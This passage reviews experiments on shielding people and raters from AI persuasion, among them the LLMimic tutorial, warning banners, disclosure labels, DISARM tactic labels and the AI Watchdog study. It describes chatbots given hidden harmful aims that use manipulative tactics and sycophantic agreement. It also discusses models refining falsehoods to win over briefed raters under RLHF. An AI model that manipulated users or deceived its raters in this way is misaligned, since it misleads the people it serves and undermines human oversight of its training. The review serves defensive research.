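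The models' credibility ratings did get better at separating false notices from legitimate ones, but their actions did not become more discriminating. Even without a warning, the models acted on between 27% and 99% of the false notices they had just rated untrustworthy. An organiser who trains or briefs an AI rater should therefore test the verdict that the project will use, since a separate credibility score may improve even if the verdict does not.

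Kanaan and colleagues also trained two models on 249 genuine notices and 249 false ones, which the models learned to refuse. Both models then carried out fewer harmful actions in response to real scam messages and false claims that were not in the training data. This is some evidence that the training transfers, but the protection weakened when the models did not have to rate credibility first.

### Playing the part of a language model

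Some lessons teach people about the AI itself instead of its arguments. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which people act as a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate model answers, and then choose between two responses to earn a reward, as in RLHF. A score changes after each choice. Some exercises involve persuasion, such as writing a message that encourages someone to lose weight.

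The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to LLMimic or an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each person then interacted with one of three AI persuaders based on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, another asked for money without naming a cause, and the third helped people book a hotel while promoting certain "featured" hotels. All payments were imaginary, though the researchers asked people to treat them as real.

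LLMimic players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the video group (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.99, p = .045). The drop in the share of people persuaded is smaller than 42%. If half the video group had been persuaded, an odds ratio of 0.58 would correspond to about 37% of the LLMimic group. The interval almost reaches 1, so the true effect could be close to zero.

It is doubtful that players learned to tell honest persuasion from dishonest. They gave in less often in all three scenarios, including the appeal for a real charity, and Fan, Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build general resistance to persuasion. But the researchers also point to two signs of better judgement. Among people who agreed to pay, LLMimic players gave more to the charity ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the persuader without a cause ($43.18 against $60.82). The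 players also rated the hotel assistant as more truthful than the video group did.

Neither sign is strong. The comparison of payments leaves out everyone who refused, and only about a third of the video group paid the persuader without a cause, so those averages come from few people. The higher rating for the hotel assistant may even be a mistake. The study classes hotel booking as ethical persuasion, but ChatGPT labelled biased information as the assistant's most common tactic. A better test would have the same assistant recommend the best hotel to some people and a worse one to others, then compare how often each group followed its advice.

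The tutorial's effect is also hard to explain. LLMimic players rated their own knowledge of AI higher than the video group rated theirs, but people who gave themselves higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. An organiser therefore can't assume that raters who know more about how models work will be harder to mislead.

### Warnings and AI labels

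A few sentences of warning may protect people about as well as a tutorial. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with a chatbot that tried to change their view. Some first read that language models can sound confident without being accurate, can have instructions to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue. This warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable further difference.

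In absolute terms the effect was small, about two points on a 100-point scale. That is only a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning, which probably differs from the percentage because the percentage and the point averages weight the topics differently. Trust in AI did not fall significantly, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that the warning did not create general distrust. But nobody in the experiment talked to a chatbot whose only aim was to inform them, so it is unclear whether the warned group would have dismissed good advice too.

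Telling people that they are talking to an AI does not seem to make them harder to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a label with 1,500 British adults just before a European Union rule requiring this disclosure took effect. A chatbot argued for one of 60 policies, and support rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. Nearly everyone noticed the label, but 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI anyway. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim, support rose by 6.3 points.

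Telling people about a chatbot's aims does not always help, however. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked with a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot always took their side. Some of them saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong". They trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective, but they were about as sure they were right as people who saw no banner, and no more willing to make amends. The study cannot rule out an effect of up to about d = 0.2 on how right people felt.

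The difference may arise because a warning encourages people to keep their initial opinion, which protects them from a chatbot that argues against that opinion but not from one that agrees with it. If so, a warning would help raters who have noticed an error in an answer resist being persuaded that it is correct. It would help less with raters who initially believe the wrong answer, and it could make others reject a correct answer that surprises them.

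Disclosure also seems to offer little protection in online shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot had instructions to promote it, compared with 22.4% when they used an ordinary search page. The study concludes that disclosures like those already common in online shops appear insufficient.

### Labels that name each tactic

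The largest effect so far came from labels on individual messages. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) recruited 488 Americans who were interested in asking an AI for advice. Each person chose a topic from those they felt least sure about, then exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot that had a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. The chatbot could use any of 17 manipulative tactics, such as flattery or false scarcity.

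About half of the participants used DISARM, an interface that exposes these tactics. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that it could be manipulative and a short tutorial on the labels. From then on, a label under each manipulative reply identified the type of pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the label highlighted the relevant words and showed the tactic's name, how it might influence the reader and what hidden aim it might serve. Participants could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

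Everyone rated how true a statement on their topic was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position, while those with it moved 3.3. Smith and colleagues report this as a 78% reduction (d = 0.50).

The labels were unusually accurate because the chatbot planned which tactic to use before each reply, and DISARM displayed that plan. Smith and colleagues had first tried having another language model identify tactics from the text, but its agreement with two human judges was barely above chance (kappa between 0.01 and 0.11). The judges agreed with each other only moderately. An organiser labelling an ordinary model's answers would have no such plan to display, so the labels would probably be much less reliable.

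The experiment also doesn't show that the labels produced the whole effect. People with DISARM also saw a general notice and a tutorial, while the others saw no warning. A general warning alone reduced persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, so the notice may account for part of the 78%. Every chatbot in the DISARM study was manipulative, so people who rejected all its advice would have done well. A fair test would include an honest adviser, and preferably some false labels on honest replies.

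The labels did not lead most people to actively challenge the chatbot. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from people who had DISARM, and about 40% showed no resistance at all. In another 28%, people disputed the chatbot's reasoning or facts, and in fewer than 5% they confronted it about its motives. People who more often disputed its claims moved less towards its position, but they may have been harder to persuade from the start.

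### Lessons beforehand or warnings in the moment

Live labels have an advantage over a lesson because people don't have to remember anything. Only one of these experiments, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), compared the two directly. It asked 150 people to use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten points, the chatbot used one of five manipulative techniques, such as flattery, favouring a brand or pretending to have human memories.

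Two groups received an inoculation lesson before they started. One read about the five techniques, and the other also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Two more groups had no lesson but saw an animated dog that barked whenever another language model detected manipulation. The dog showed a question about the chatbot's message. One group could dismiss the question, and the other had to answer it in writing. The remaining group had no help.

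| Help | Choices that followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Lesson beforehand, reading only | 60.0% |
| Lesson beforehand, with a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that people had to answer | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference compared with no help. This doesn't show that live warnings work better than lessons, because with 30 people in each group, the 6.3-point difference between that warning and the reading-only lesson is hardly larger than its standard error of about 5.2 points. Both lessons came close to significance, and the live warning that required an answer did slightly worse than either lesson.

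The writing exercise added almost nothing to the lesson's effect, although inoculation theory predicts that people learn more when they produce the examples themselves. Having to answer the dog did not help either. Perhaps the interruptions annoyed people, or people wrote whatever would let them continue, because the interface accepted any reply.

One choice had something close to a right answer. The chatbot praised a hotel that was more expensive and had worse reviews than the alternative, and people could check both facts on Google. Half of the group without help chose it, compared with 13% of the group that saw live warnings they could dismiss. The warnings helped even though about a third of them appeared on messages where the researchers had not planned any manipulation.

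A live warning may change a decision without teaching the person to recognise the technique. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never did. People given a lesson flagged about 10% of the manipulative messages, while those given a dismissable live warning flagged 4%, about the same as those given no help. The differences were not significant, and people may have seen no need to flag a message that the warning had already identified. Still, the results provide no evidence that live warnings build a skill people could use on their own.

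The DISARM study doesn't show what remains without the labels either, since nobody used them and then talked to a chatbot without them. Some distrust may remain, because after the researchers revealed the manipulation to everyone, people who had used DISARM lost more of their belief that AI assistants in general have users' best interests in mind (d = −0.32). This could make them more careful with the next chatbot, but also more likely to dismiss good advice. To find out, an organiser could remove the labels from a random share of raters' tasks and compare how well they judge right and wrong answers.

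### Later tests, adapting persuaders and correct answers

None of the studies of people in this section tested them on a later day, so they don't show how long these lessons and warnings work. Inoculation effects faded in earlier studies, which suggests that a briefing would need repeating. People don't have to remember a label or banner that stays on the screen, but they may stop noticing it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect of their disclosure could weaken as people get used to it, and raters would see such a label hundreds of times.

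A longer study suggests that short experiments also exaggerate how much covert persuasion happens in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot for their own purposes. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to persuade them. This is less reassuring for raters, whose job is to read answers written to win their approval.

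The studies also provide little evidence about how well people judge correctness, which is what raters have to do. Guo and colleagues came closest by having participants judge true and false claims, but a typical claim was a single sentence of under 20 words, without the reasoning and evidence that make a wrong answer persuasive. In most of the other experiments, people gave opinions or made choices that had no right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues cite one study that did involve errors, Puppart and Aru (2025), which found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. None of the studies in this section recruited professional raters or tested whether a lesson improved their verdicts on AI answers.

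No persuader in these experiments learned from trained people how to overcome their training. The DISARM chatbot backed off when someone resisted, but it did not develop new tactics in response to the labels. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately withheld from their chatbot which disclosure a person had seen.

Guo and colleagues tested part of the problem by giving the model that wrote the falsehoods their map of which strategies were common and how they fitted together. Simulated raters found its claims more believable with the map (2.94 out of 7) than without it (2.68). After the full briefing, the same raters found these improved claims less believable than they had found the ordinary ones without a briefing. However, this test contained no true claims, so greater suspicion of every claim would have produced the same result. The model also had no information about which claims the briefed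 raters still believed. RLHF supplies that information, because it rewards a model for whatever its raters accept. A realistic test would train raters, use their verdicts to train the model further, and then measure how many of its new wrong answers they accept.
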